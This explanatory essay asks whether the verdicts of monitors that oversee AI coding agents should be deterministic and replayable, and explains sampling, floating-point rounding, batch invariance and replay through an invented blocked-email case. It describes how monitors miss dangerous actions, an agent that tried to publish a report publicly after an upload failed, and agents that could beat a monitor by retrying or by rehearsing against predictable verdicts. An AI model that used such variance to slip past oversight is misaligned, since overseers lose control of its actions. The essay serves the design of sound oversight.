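# Should oversight decisions about AI behaviour be deterministic and replayable?

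## What does it mean for an oversight decision to be deterministic or replayable?

A monitor is software that examines an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and returns a verdict on them. Monitors have become common along with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files, query databases and send email, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. People used to approve these actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Software now does much of this approving.

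The verdict is the monitor's decision on one case. Many monitors have only two possible verdicts. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a checking layer for agents that has four: allow runs the action, warn runs it but shows the operator a caution, block refuses it, and review suspends it until a person has looked at it.

Monitors also differ in when they act. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a separate model reviews its requests to do anything outside. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which denied seven. Other checks run while the agent works. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code scans tool results for planted instructions and stops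 the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. A monitor can also review stored transcripts afterwards, too late to prevent anything. Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions from May and June 2026 for how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

### How a language model arrives at a verdict

Some monitors are policy engines, programs that apply written rules to structured facts about an action, such as the recipient's address or the label on a file. A policy engine always gives the same answer for the same facts and rules. Model-based monitors instead get their verdict from a trained model, often a general-purpose language model whose prompt contains the policy and a record of what the agent did.

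A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the top token has a probability of 0.637 and the runner-up 0.202. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 0.869, and raising it to 2 reduces that probability to 0.453, without changing the scores. Temperature therefore controls how much chance affects the choice. At zero, the program takes the highest-scoring token, while at higher temperatures it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

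The model's random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers. Hydari and Iqbal show by induction that two copies of a model with the same weights, text, settings and generator state will write the same output, token for token, provided that the underlying arithmetic also gives identical results. Rounding and other traffic on a shared server can prevent this.

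Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so when a monitor reasons in writing before it answers, one different word near the start can change the rest of the argument and the verdict. Claude Code's monitor first emits a single token, yes or no, on whether to block. It reasons at length in a second pass only if that token is yes.

### The customer file

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to send last quarter's renewal figures to the accountants. The agent finds a spreadsheet containing the figures and the names, addresses and balances of several hundred customers, and attaches it to an email to an address outside the company. A monitor checks the email before it is sent and blocks it. The manager objects because the company has a contract with the accountants, she asked for exactly this, and she is fairly sure a similar email went through in the spring.

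The case is invented, but similar ones have happened. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the monitor stopped it. That decision was easy because nobody had asked for publication. The manager in the invented case did ask for something, and it is harder to decide what her request covered. In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic's engineers examined, the monitor had the same difficulty. It recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action.

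Three people now have questions about the blocked email.

- An auditor would ask which version of the monitor produced the verdict, what exactly it had as input, whether anyone could have altered the record since, and whether the same email would meet the same verdict today.
- The manager would ask what the trouble was: the address, the spreadsheet or the way she worded the request. She would want to know why the spring email passed, whether a second try might get through, and who can overrule the block.
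- The operator, here the company's IT department, would ask whether the block was a mistake and whether it will recur, whether a fix for this email would let worse ones out, and whether the agent could beat the monitor just by trying again.

### Properties that people run together

A monitor is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same fully specified input. A rule that forbids sending files after office hours is deterministic only if the time of day counts as part of the input. For a language model monitor, the input includes the model version, prompt, settings and seed as well as the email being checked.

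Replay means reconstructing a past decision from retained records, and this can fail even when the system is deterministic. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, fitted the same simple statistical model to credit data twice, the second time with more records. Each version gave the same score every time across ten runs, but the two versions' scores differed. For one applicant, the old version gave 0.5580, just above the 0.55 cut-off for a denial, while the new version gave 0.5488, which meant a referral. A lender who had kept only the new version could not reproduce the denial by rerunning it. Of the 1,937 applications held out for testing, 23 changed outcome between versions.

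Stability is a separate property, meaning that the verdict doesn't change when something irrelevant does. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded a safety policy, had three annotators certify that the meaning was unchanged, and gave both wordings to language models that judged records of agent behaviour. They also reran the identical prompt to measure how much verdicts changed without rewording, and subtracted that amount. Rewording still flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts among four smaller models, though a larger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no change beyond that seen in reruns. So a monitor might block the manager's email a thousand times in a row, then allow it because someone moved the policy's exceptions to the top of the page.

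A verdict is explainable if someone can trace it to the inputs and rules that produced it. Repeating a verdict does not explain it, since a monitor can return "block" every time without giving a reason. OpenAI's monitor returns a rationale with each denial, which helps the agent find another route, but a plausible rationale may not describe what produced the verdict. In Han's credit case, even a perfectly accurate account of the refreshed model's logic could leave the denied applicant with no explanation of the denial.

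A verdict can have all of these properties and still be wrong. Han also gave 32 real credit applications to a small language model at temperature zero. The model repeated its decision and complete record byte for byte in every case, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the earlier statistical model had denied. A monitor that approved everything in the same way would permit every action it should have blocked or sent for review, and each of those verdicts would be a false allow.

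"The same verdict" needs a precise definition, because runs can reach the same decision while taking different actions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on invented office tasks and compared their records. One configuration reached the same decision in every run on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one had also called the tool that alerts a human.

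Measured consistency also depends on how disagreements are counted. The flip rate is how often two runs of the same monitor on the same case disagree. Khatchadourian instead counts the cases on which all runs agree, and notes that a system that returns one label nine times in ten would be unanimous 73% of the time over three runs but only 43% over eight. Its flip rate would be 18% with either number of runs.

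### Running it again and playing it back

The word "replay" covers two activities. Re-execution runs the monitor again on the stored inputs and compares the new result with the old. Recorded playback steps through the stored outputs without running the model. Khatchadourian uses the word for re-execution under stated conditions. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes *NovaFabric*, a system that seals records of agent runs against tampering, and uses the word mainly for reconstruction from the sealed record, because a live model may answer differently. A later paper on the same system, *NovaFabric* (2026), treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model after a month as a new experiment.

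Mixed forms fall in between, and their names are confusing. In *NovaFabric*, "mocked" replay reruns the surrounding program with the model's stored answers, without running the model. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), "mock" replay does nearly the reverse. It feeds stored tool results to a live model, usually a newer one, to see whether the verdict changes. An auditor who hears that a vendor supports mock replay therefore can't tell from the term whether the model runs again.

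Playback can show the auditor what the monitor received and returned when it blocked the email. It only repeats that record, so it can't show whether the monitor would block the email again. Investigating the manager's complaint about bad luck or the operator's worry about retries requires re-execution.

### Deterministic does not mean rule-based

People often treat "deterministic" as another word for "rule-based", and the four monitors below show why that is a mistake.

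| Monitor | Where the verdict comes from | Result of a rerun | What a rerun needs | The customer file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Written rules applied to structured facts | Same | The old rules and the facts as they stood | Blocks any file labelled as customer data that is going outside |
| Trained classifier, run deterministically | A score from learned weights, set against a fixed threshold | Same | The old weights, threshold and preparation code, with matching arithmetic | Blocks because the score is over the threshold; nobody wrote a rule about accountants |
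| Language model with a recorded seed | Text drawn token by token with known pseudo-random numbers | Same, if everything else matches | Seed, prompt, settings, model version and matching arithmetic | Weighs in writing whether the manager authorised the email, and repeats that text exactly |
| Language model with no control over its randomness | Text drawn in a way that the operator cannot fix | May differ | No rerun is sure to match; playback of stored outputs remains | May block on one run and allow on the next |

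*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a policy engine that belongs in the top row. In its worked example, secret data bound for an external destination forces a denial, and a rerun on frozen inputs reproduces the outcome. Han's credit model belongs in the row below because its weights were derived from data, though it was as repeatable as a set of written rules. Even a language model that samples its words can be fully deterministic if the seed is recorded. A monitor often belongs in the bottom row because of the terms on which its operator rents the model. Han could set the temperature on models run locally, but the commercial service in the same study rejected the setting.

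### Two views of what oversight needs

On one view, someone else must be able to reproduce any decision that is enforced against you. The computer scientist Edward Felten gave the simplest case in a passage reproduced on P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms* page. If a procedure is deterministic and public and its inputs are known, anyone can run it and check the result. A law review article of the same name, whose abstract appears on The Living Library, calls the value at stake procedural regularity, meaning that one announced set of rules applies in the same way to every case. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for its agent governance toolkit, keeps language models out of the allow-or-deny step so that decisions are reproducible and explainable, and require little enough computation to run before every action. It concedes that any nuanced reading of open text must happen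 elsewhere, for instance when people draft the policies. The developer Simon Willison also has a security concern. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he distrusts AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is "non-deterministic by nature", and would rather have a sandbox that limits files and network connections in a fixed way.

The opposing view is that rules match surface features, as *AgentTrust* says of its own, and so cannot separate two actions that look alike but differ in intent. An email to the accountants and an email to a data thief may differ only in an address that no rule lists. Trębacz and colleagues say that their monitor "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" and that they do not expect guarantees from it. Their sandbox still settles most actions by fixed limits, and the model judges the rest. The human reviewers whom such a monitor replaces were not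 consistent either. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the monitor caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. On this view, variation may even be useful, because disagreement between runs can mark a borderline case for a person to review, and an agent will find it harder to rehearse against a monitor whose verdict it cannot predict.

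## Why can the same monitor return different verdicts on the same case?

Suppose the manager's agent resends the blocked email a minute later with the same spreadsheet attached, and this time the monitor allows it. The IT department may have chosen a setting that lets the monitor's verdicts vary. If not, the cause could be rounding differences on a server shared with other customers, or a record that somebody edited between the two attempts.

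### Sampling

At any temperature above zero, the program deliberately uses chance to choose each token. It lays the candidate tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. If a monitor gives "block" a probability of 0.7 and "allow" 0.3, two independent runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

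A recorded seed reproduces the random draw, but the verdict also depends on where the boundary between the two tokens lies. If draws up to 0.700 mean "block" on the first run and draws up to 0.699 mean "block" on the second, a draw of 0.6995 gives "block" the first time and "allow" the second. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, but hosted models still vary because their token scores shift slightly from run to run.

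### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. With three digits, 1230 plus 23.4 comes to 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. What gets lost depends on the order in which the program adds. Horace He gives an extreme example in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

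(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is too small to register next to the huge number, so it disappears. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The same article reports that adding one set of eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders gave 102 different results.

A language model's scores are computed from sums with thousands of terms. Operators commonly run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores 7 binary digits of fraction, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in both formats. In bfloat16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each small number is too small on its own to change the total. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

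### Server load

This wouldn't matter if the program always added in the same order. The usual explanation for why the order varies is that a GPU splits a sum among many cores, and whichever core finishes first adds its part first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, attributing the order to thread scheduling.

Thinking Machines argues that this account is mostly wrong for inference, which means running a trained model. Some kernels, the small programs that carry out single numerical operations on a GPU, add numbers in the order they arrive, but computing a language model's next scores usually requires none of these kernels. There is normally enough separate work for each core to compute a whole sum by itself, and when several cores share a sum, the kernel combines their parts in a fixed order. As a check, Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and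 got the same bits every time.

The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does change between runs. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole row of numbers. With a small one, many cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several of them and adds the partial results. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but they round at different points. When Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms were as large as about a million. Rerunning the script gives the same difference, because nothing in it is random.

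Batch size depends on how busy the server is. The manager's email might share the machine with three other requests on the first attempt and sixty on the second. The server would return identical answers to an identical set of requests, but a customer controls only one of those requests and can't see the others. The article concludes that changing load is the main reason nearly all hosted models' answers vary at temperature zero, whether the models run on GPUs or other processors.

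Thinking Machines tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 later split into at least 72 different texts. Thinking Machines then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which keep the order of addition the same whatever else is in the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

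Only the kernels changed, so the test is good evidence that batching caused the variation on that server. But it used only one prompt, and it doesn't show how much of the variation in a commercial service comes from load rather than the other causes below.

One of those is the server's cache of earlier requests. When two prompts begin with the same text, serving programs usually save the intermediate results for that text and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. This would help a monitor whose prompts all open with the same long policy. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) eliminated the effect of load by sending one request at a time, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. With prefix caching off, reruns reproduced every token and every reported probability, over 277,280 tokens. With it on, the answer could depend on whether the server reused saved results or recomputed them.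 For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that difference changed the course of 37.4% of simulated agent tasks at 16-bit precision, and 82.5% when the weights were compressed to four bits. Restoring the cache to the same state before each run eliminated the differences between reruns.

The effect of caching fits the argument about load, because Thinking Machines also says that scores must not depend on how the server divides up a request, and caching the opening divides it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects in the default mode of vLLM, a popular serving program. Changing the batch left the scores bit-for-bit identical in 177 of 296 comparisons for one Llama model, and reusing a cached opening did so in only 3 of 14.

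### From rounding to verdict

A small difference in scores between runs usually doesn't change the verdict, because the top token is well ahead, but it can when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose a monitor scores "allow" at 4.125 and "block" at 4.15625, so it blocks an email. These scores are adjacent values in bfloat16, where numbers between 4 and 8 are spaced 0.03125 apart. If rounding in a different batch raises "allow" by one step and lowers "block" by one step, the scores swap and the monitor allows the email. If only one score moved, the two would tie, and the verdict would depend on something like which token comes first in the vocabulary.

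If these are the only two tokens in contention, the probability of "block" has fallen from 50.8% to 49.2%. This would barely change the behaviour of a monitor that sampled at temperature 1, since it was already choosing each token about half the time. At temperature zero, the same shift reverses the verdict. In FP32, the representable values between 4 and 8 are spaced 65,536 times more finely, so the two tokens' scores would have to be much closer for their order to swap.

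Yuan and colleagues report a case in which two runs of a model diverged at one word. In one run, the model chose "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the other, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured where such shifts occur. They ran questions 50 times on four models and four kinds of processor, batched with other prompts in groups of up to 16, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% across the runs, while about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Most of the variation was in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it was negligible near 0 and 1.

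The scores wobble about equally for all tokens, so the pattern must come from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. For two candidates with scores z₁ and z₂, the first has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

and a small change in the gap between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. The same rounding error therefore moves an undecided probability some 25 times as far as a nearly certain one.

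For a monitor that answers in one token, the verdicts at risk of changing are therefore those where the possible answers have similar probabilities. The monitor may give "block" a probability of 0.999 for an attempt to send passwords to an unknown server, and it will return the same verdict if the case is run again. The customer file case depends on how far the manager's request extended, so its probabilities are more likely to be close together. Fu and colleagues suggest that an operator could estimate the risk from the token probabilities of a single run.

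### Experts, processors and serving software

A second kind of near-tie occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which include many large models such as Qwen3-235B. A layer in these models contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the router calculates this choice and does not make it at random. But if the lowest-scoring expert selected is only slightly ahead of the next one, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights.

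Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran a model's answers to 2,048 maths problems through two programs, one for generating text and one for training. About 10% of the routers' choices differed between the programs, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When the team made the training program reuse the generating program's choices, the measured gap between the programs' token probabilities fell by half, to near the level of a smaller model without experts, so routing caused much of the gap. The two programs differ more than two reruns on one server would, so the 94% figure is not an estimate of how many tokens would be routed differently between reruns.

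Even with the same experts, the program has to add up their outputs, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order. Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, tested this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sends each token to six experts whose outputs can be added in 720 orders. Zhu changed only this order, in a single layer, and had the model continue a Chinese sentence about a friend who phoned yesterday. Under one way of rounding, the 720 orders reduced to 360 distinct cases. The story turned to layoffs in 202, to hiring in 113 and to something else in 45. Under the rounding scheme that matches the model's normal behaviour, none of the reorderings Zhu tested changed the text. Zhu did not measure how often such changes happen in deployment.

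Hardware also matters, partly because the type and number of machines affect how the sums are divided up. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve set-ups for one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, both run in bfloat16 on the AIME'24 mathematics competition.

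| Model | Accuracy (percentage points) | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a reasoning model | 1.71 | 211 |

The accuracy figure is coarse because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the reasoning model's accuracy varied by only about one point, though the length of its answers varied by 2,774 tokens. The text of more than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged somewhere across the twelve set-ups in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

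Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues found more with larger ones. They may disagree because Yuan's team compared different set-ups, while Fu's repeated runs within a set-up. An operator can't rely on either large or small batches to make a monitor's verdicts consistent.

The serving program can affect a model's output even on a single GPU handling one request at a time. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models at temperature zero in five serving programs and a reference program. One reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points. Rounding probably doesn't explain all of this variation. The lowest maths score came from Ollama, and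 without it the range shrinks to about five points. The study traces part of the variation to the programs' default settings for processing the model's scores for possible next tokens, which an operator can correct. Still, a company that tests its monitor in one program and deploys it in another may get somewhat different verdicts.

### When the model or the evidence has changed

A company that rents its monitor's model may also get different verdicts because the provider has changed the system without changing the model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of the model. Providers can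 also change the hidden instructions, safety filters or request routing without changing the weights. A seed does not protect against any of these changes, because it only fixes the random draws within one version.

Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities fluctuated even between identical requests, so the team looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes on 29 of the services. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these could alter a verdict on a borderline email.

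Sometimes the verdict changes because the information the monitor looks up has changed. A monitor might check the accountants' address in a register of suppliers, or retrieve the company's current policy on customer data. The contract may have been on file in the spring and since expired, or the register may have taken too long to respond today, so the monitor went ahead without it. The manager sees the same email both times, but the monitor's input also includes whatever it looked up, so even a fully deterministic monitor could return different verdicts. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the random seed does not stop a web page or a database entry from changing.

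### Why long reasoning gives more room to diverge

A near-tie between candidate tokens can change a monitor's output at any token it generates, and every token becomes part of the input for those that follow. A monitor that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict therefore has far more chances to diverge on a rerun than one that answers in a single token. If each token had an independent one in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, the single-token monitor would diverge in 0.01% of reruns and the reasoning monitor in about 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

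Measurements by Fu and colleagues imply that, in practice, the risk is concentrated at the few tokens where the model is undecided. Written reasoning seems to contain many of these, because there are often several sensible ways to start the next sentence. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens in reasoning models often have nearly equal probabilities. Length also explains part of the difference they found between reasoning models and others, since they let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

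Differences can also build up unseen, because the model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuses them. Two runs may print the same words while their stored numbers drift apart. In a separate test on 50 prompts, Zhu picked the reordering that disturbed each model state the most and checked when the text changed. It had changed for 12 prompts after 8 tokens, 24 prompts after 16 tokens and 36 prompts after 32 tokens.

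Two runs of a monitor can reason differently and still reach the same verdict, such as that the email should stay blocked. In the maths part of *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. But stable overall accuracy doesn't help a person whose own verdict changes. A different verdict is probably more likely when a monitor uses tools while it reasons, because one different token can lead it to open a different file and base the rest of its reasoning on different evidence.

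Claude Code's two-stage monitor limits the risk from rounding for most actions, because a single token decides whether an action passes the first stage. In the second stage, where the monitor reasons at length, the probability of the final word can be misleading. Once the monitor has written that the manager never agreed to share addresses and balances, "block" may be almost certain, and an operator who looked only at that last token would conclude that rounding could not change the verdict. Yet a different word several hundred tokens earlier might have led the monitor to consider the contract with the accountants and answer "allow" with equal confidence.

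## How can model inference be made exactly repeatable, and what does it cost?

A company that runs its own monitor can stop server load from changing the verdict on the manager's email, most directly by replacing every kernel whose order of addition depends on the batch. Thinking Machines did this in its Feynman test, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. It lists three operations that need new kernels: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. All three add up many numbers. The model's other operations treat each number separately, so batch size doesn't affect them.

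### Kernels that always add in the same order

Inside the model, a row of several thousand numbers represents each token. Normalisation rescales the row so that its numbers don't grow or shrink too far. The usual form, RMSNorm, divides each number by the row's root mean square and multiplies it by a learned weight wᵢ:

yᵢ = wᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

Only the sum under the root depends on the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel gives each row to a single core, which always adds the squares in the same order. If there are more rows than cores, each core takes several rows. If there are fewer, some cores sit idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split the rows among them. Thinking Machines accepts the idle cores because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

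In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. A GPU cuts the result into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core, which can compute that tile's sums from start to finish. But a 1,024-by-1,024 result makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, and a data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H100 has more than 100 cores. To use the remaining cores, an ordinary kernel library may split each sum among several cores. For small batches, it may also switch to smaller tiles, whose processor instructions can add the products in a different order. Thinking Machines compiled one tile configuration, used it for every batch size and never split a sum.

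Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels ran about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, tested the same kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that their peak speed was 63% lower. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication could take up to 36 times as long when the sums were long and the result had few columns. Gond and colleagues attribute part of the gap to newer GPU features that the Thinking Machines kernel doesn't use, so better engineering could recover some of the lost speed.

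Attention is the hardest of the three. To generate a token, the model combines information from all the earlier tokens, which is stored in the KV cache. The kernel processes the tokens in blocks of, say, 32. If 80 tokens are already in the cache and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the first and two for the second. If all 128 tokens were new, it would need only four blocks and would group the additions differently. The fix is to write the new tokens into the cache first and then process all the tokens as one list.

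The second difficulty is that a single core would take too long to process a long cache, so kernels divide the work among several. They normally choose the number of parts based on how many cores are free. A cache of 1,000 tokens might be split into four parts of 250 on a quiet server and two parts of 500 on a busy one. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts. With a size of 256, the same cache is always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however many cores share the work.

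SGLang, another widely used serving program, adopted these kernels in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a further way one customer's request could affect another's. Servers read long prompts in chunks, here up to 8,192 tokens long. If two 6,000-token prompts arrive together, the first chunk fits all of one and cuts the other after 2,192 tokens. When attention works in parts of 2,048 tokens, the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second part. A shorter first prompt would move the cut. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens and leaves the remainder for the next chunk.

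LMSYS tested deterministic mode by sending the same prompts to Qwen3-8B in 50 trials with varying batches. In normal mode, a single prompt produced three or four distinct outputs, depending on the attention software. In a harder test, which used prompts of different lengths cut from one long text, one prompt produced 18 distinct outputs. Deterministic mode produced only one distinct output for every prompt.

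### Repeatable sampling

Identical scores are enough for a monitor that runs at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the random draw must repeat too, and the standard sampling function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, can give a request different draws when the batch changes. SGLang instead computes the randomness from the request's own seed. A hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, turns the seed into a random-looking number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each candidate token i. The program converts this number into what statisticians call Gumbel noise, adds it to the token's score zᵢ divided by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

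total for token i = zᵢ/T + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

With noise of this shape, each token is chosen exactly as often as in ordinary sampling. For example, a monitor might give "block" a probability of 0.7 and "allow" 0.3. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.357 and −1.204, can serve as the scaled scores. If the hash produces 0.2 for "block" and 0.6 for "allow", the noise is −0.476 and 0.672. The totals are then −0.833 and −0.532, so the monitor allows the email. The same seed produces the same noise on every rerun, so the operator can repeat the verdict. The verdict still depends on chance, because a different seed might have produced a block.

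As with any recorded seed, this only works reliably if the scores repeat too, so it needs batch-invariant kernels.

### What the built-in modes cost

vLLM and SGLang now have a deterministic mode that operators can switch on. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, contains some of the newest measurements. The table compares them with earlier ones.

| Measured by | Set-up | Cost of repeatability |
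|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Its own kernels in vLLM; Qwen3-8B on one GPU; 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens | 55 seconds instead of 26; 42 with a better attention kernel |
| LMSYS | SGLang; Qwen3-8B on one H200 GPU; 256 requests with 1,024 to 8,192 tokens each way | 34.35% more time on average with the two faster attention programs |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang; Llama-3.1-8B on H100 GPUs; 4,096 requests | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
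| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM; three large models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang; Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B on four H100 GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM; the same models and GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per token |

Losing 74% of throughput means the same work takes nearly four times as long. The moderate figures come from models with about eight billion parameters, and the worst from much larger models spread over several GPUs. A company with a large monitoring model should therefore not plan around the 34% figure.

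Deterministic inference can increase waiting time by more than it increases processing time. When Gond and colleagues sent 12 requests a second to SGLang, its deterministic mode raised the median time to a complete answer from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 requests a second, the median rose from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, presumably because a slower server builds up a queue. An agent has to wait that long for every action its monitor must approve, which may limit how many actions the company chooses to check.

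Support has broadened since these modes first appeared. In September 2025, SGLang's mode did not support mixture-of-experts models and ran on at most two GPUs. By August 2026, Zhao and colleagues could run vLLM's mode on two such models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3. Xin and colleagues found in November that both programs' modes were batch-invariant for Qwen3-30B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, on four GPUs. Some developers also build in batch invariance from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference and calls their overhead "minimal".

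This helps a company that rents its monitor through an API only if the provider uses such kernels. To guarantee repeatability, the provider would also have to rule out unannounced version changes, so setting a temperature or seed is not enough.

### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

A batch-invariant mode slows down every request on the server, including those that don't need it. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together and got 931 tokens per second in SGLang's standard mode. When just one of the eleven had to be repeatable, SGLang had to process them all in deterministic mode, and the rate fell to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 because it did extra work only for the one request. It treats such a request as follows:

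1. The server reads the prompt without mixing it with other requests and produces the first token of the answer.
2. It generates the next tokens in the ordinary fast way, in whatever batch happens to be running.
3. After a set number of tokens, the same model processes them again in a verification pass, which always has the same size and therefore the same order of addition.
4. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If they don't, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the verification pass's token at that point and discards the rest.
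5. It replaces the cached numbers from the fast run with those from the verification pass and carries on.

Suppose the fast run produces "the manager never agreed to share balances", but the verification pass selects "only" instead of "never". The server keeps "the manager only" and regenerates the rest of the sentence. Every token it releases either matches the verification pass or comes from it. Other traffic can't affect that pass, so the whole answer is repeatable on the same model, hardware and software. Each verification pass adds at least one token, so the process can't get stuck.

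Checking is faster than generating because the pass handles many tokens in parallel. When all 4,096 requests needed repeatable answers, the number of rollbacks ranged from 0 to 3,351 across eight workloads, and the server recomputed at most 11% of the tokens. A monitor that answers with a single token would avoid even this extra work, since that token comes from the first step.

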